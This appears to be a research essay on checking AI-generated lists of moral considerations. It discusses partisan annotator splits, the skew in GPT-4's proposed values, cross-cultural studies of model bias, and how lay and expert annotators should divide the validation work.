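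| Redistributing rich people's land | Efficiency: poor people may put unused land to better use | 11 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Selling weapons to Saudi Arabia | Right to life of civilians | 19 of 19 | 9 of 14 |
| Giving people things for free | Personal responsibility: people should earn what they get | 4 of 16 | 8 of 9 |
| Hugging someone | Social norms may call for a hug | 13 of 22 | 13 of 13 |
| Scolding your saintly father at a wedding | Emotional expression | 23 of 29 | 6 of 6 |

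(These counts probably include people who only lean one way, since about three of the 45 conservatives would have seen a typical item.)

Liberals and conservatives differed by an average of 49 percentage points on these six items. But liberals agreed more on three and conservatives on the other three, so their overall averages were only seven points apart (73% and 66%). A dataset could contain hundreds of divisive items and still show almost equal average agreement in the two groups.

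However, these six items were the most divergent of 683, and a list that long can contain large splits by chance even if the two groups did not differ. If liberals and conservatives were equally likely to accept the claim about the fugitive, a split at least as uneven as 16 of 17 against 7 of 17 would occur about 0.24% of the time, or once or twice across 683 items with similar numbers of people. The land example is even weaker evidence, because it depends on three conservatives.

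Some of the splits are still plausible. Liberals and conservatives probably differ on whether people should earn what they receive. To find out which splits are real, a researcher could put these six items to 50 new people on each side. A true gap as large as the one for the fugitive would be obvious in a sample of that size.

A real split could also come from different readings of the situation rather than different values. The date and place suggest someone escaping slavery, but the situation doesn't say so, and some participants may have pictured an ordinary criminal. GPT-4's claim that helping the fugitive shows compassion had 82% agreement overall. Adding a sentence about why the person is fleeing would show whether participants disagreed about the duty or the facts.

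### What GPT-4 tends to propose

Annotators can only approve or reject what the generator produces, so its tendencies matter too. Chiu and colleagues sorted the values in DailyDilemmas using several theories from psychology, sociology and philosophy. Under Moral Foundations Theory, fairness was the most common foundation at 35%, and purity was rare. Among nine virtues taken from Aristotle, truthfulness made up more than half, followed by courage at 22% and patience at 12%.

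They also used the two scales of the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. GPT-4's values fell more often on the second scale. Chiu and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 emphasises self-expression and quality of life over religion, family and authority, and they note that English-speaking countries lean towards self-expression. But values about survival also count towards the second scale, so the higher count alone doesn't show which end GPT-4 favoured.

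It is also hard to tell how much of this skew comes from GPT-4. The seed actions were mostly about everyday relationships, where honesty comes up often, and the cut-off for rare values may also have removed considerations such as ritual cleanliness and dietary law. To separate these causes, researchers would need to ask people from several countries to list values for the same dilemmas, then compare their lists with GPT-4's before removing any rare values.

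Other research gives some reason to suspect the training text. *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study by Santy and colleagues, which found that GPT-4's answers about social norms were closest to those of Western, white, English-speaking, college-educated and younger people. Many online annotators also fit that description, which would make the model and the annotators more likely to overlook the same things.

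*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compares language models with international surveys. Most topics appeared more acceptable, and less disputed between cultures, in the models' outputs than in the surveys. Multilingual models were not convincingly better than models trained on one language, so training on more languages may not be enough to correct this.

More recent models come closer to the surveys on average. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) tested 20 models on 23 moral topics across 64 countries. The best models' ratings correlated at about 0.90 with answers to the World Values Survey, but the models still matched the surveys better for Western countries than for the rest of the world.

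These two comparisons concern how acceptable an action is, but a model can list considerations without reaching a verdict. A model that rates divorce as acceptable may still list the sanctity of marriage if prompted for every relevant value. A builder can therefore use the research to identify considerations a model might underrate, then check whether its lists include them.

### Annotators outside the United States

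Several studies have used annotators in other countries, but they asked about something other than the individual items on a model's list.

To make models reflect the values of particular countries, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, converted answers from a large international survey into training examples. They then trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each country they tested. To see whether this had worked, they recruited 68 people in India, 75 in Brazil and 33 in Japan. Each person read ten dilemmas and, for each, chose which of two answers was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country.

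| Country | Chose the trained model over the original |
|---|---|
| India | 72% |
| Brazil | 58% (not significantly above 50%) |
| Japan | 71% |
| Overall | 66% |

The evaluators judged whole answers, each with a decision and a short explanation. Their preferences could therefore reflect the decision, the reasons or the tone, and don't show whether any one consideration was relevant or whether something was missing. The researchers also picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, which made the differences easier to see. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary dilemmas.

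Agarwal and colleagues asked evaluators about typical values in their countries because they couldn't recruit nationally representative samples. About 74% of the evaluators were men, and 55% were under 30. Of the 68 evaluators in India, 52 were under 30 and none were over 59. Asking a young man in India what he thinks most Indians value reduces the effect of his own opinions. But he may be wrong about what older women in villages value, and nobody in the sample could correct him.

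Typicality would also be a poor standard for a list of considerations. If a fifth of a country's people think a religious rule bears on a decision, the rule isn't typical, but a good list should probably include it. A better standard might be whether a substantial number of people in the country would want to consider the item.

Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, came closer to asking about considerations. They recruited speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, who chose between two actions in a dilemma. The participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they were influenced by each of eight factors, including emotions, relationships, laws and sacred values.

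Morality was the strongest factor in every language. Sacred values mattered more to Hindi and Arabic speakers, and politeness mattered more to Chinese speakers. On a separate questionnaire, Arabic speakers gave more weight to purity, the moral foundation that rarely appeared in GPT-4's output for DailyDilemmas. An American annotator pool could therefore judge a list complete even if many Arabic speakers would consider purity missing from it.

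However, the participants rated broad factors behind their own choices and didn't see a model's list of considerations. About 80 people per language gave these detailed answers, so the averages are rough. Although the annotators were international, the dilemmas were all written in English first. Kumar and Jurgens had a Llama model write some of them from standard psychological tests and rephrase the rest from Reddit posts, then translated them all. An annotator in Cairo might judge such a dilemma thoughtfully without having faced one like it.

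In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) translated summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, each into all 14 languages. For each story and language, three people living in the matching country, who had not first been shown a model's answer, wrote down the moral of the story. This gave 588 morals. Models did the same task while imitating a native speaker from each country.

Evaluators preferred the morals from the strongest models, GPT-4o and Gemini, but the models' morals varied less between languages than people's did and drew on a narrower set of widely shared values. This matters when validating lists by asking people whether they like them, because readers can like each answer even when the answers as a whole leave out much of what people would have said.

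The human morals also differed little by country. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, morals from people with different languages scored 0.42 on average. Those from people with the same language scored 0.011 higher, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Most of the variety was between individuals. Recruiting three similar people from each of 14 countries may therefore miss a lot of the variety that a mixed group from one country would supply.

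Wu and Piper discarded about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like a model's. Removing them could have made people seem more different from models than they are, but the results held when the researchers put the discarded morals back. The same problem arises when collecting considerations online, because if participants paste in a chatbot's answer, a model's list will seem to cover human opinion better than it does.

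### Lay people and experts

Expert annotators are usually more consistent than members of the public, but there are fewer of them and they tend to have more in common. Pistilli and colleagues' detailed description of their annotators illustrates this. Five of the researchers labelled the values in 699 statements, written in five languages, about subjects such as immigration and disability rights. Their training ranged from philosophy to language technology, and three had doctorates. All five were white, between 25 and 45, and based in the US, the UK or the European Union, although the statements included 101 in Turkish and 21 from Singapore.

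Annotators flagged about 15% of the statements for discussion and found no significant disagreements. The differences were mostly about how many labels to use. For a call to fight new laws against LGBT people, two annotators wrote only "anti-discrimination", while another added "sexuality equality" and "gender inclusivity". The annotators were fairly consistent with each other, but this doesn't show that people in Turkey or Singapore would choose the same labels, or even see the same values in the statements.

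Experts seem better suited to questions that depend on definitions, such as whether an item is really a duty or repeats another item. They may also be better at finding omissions, which is one reason specialists wrote the *MoReBench* rubrics. However, experts have no special authority over what matters to other people. A philosopher can explain why filial duty might bear on a career choice, but a daughter who supports her parents is more likely to know that turning down a job can shame them in front of relatives.

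A sensible arrangement would use each pool of annotators for what it does best. People from the groups who will use the tool could write considerations for situations from their own lives before seeing the model's list. Experts could then merge duplicates and clarify definitions, but without removing an item just because it seems odd to them. A larger lay sample could then say whether they approve of each item and whether they personally agree with it. Items that experts reject but many lay people accept are worth reviewing again, because the experts may have spotted a confusion or may not share the value.
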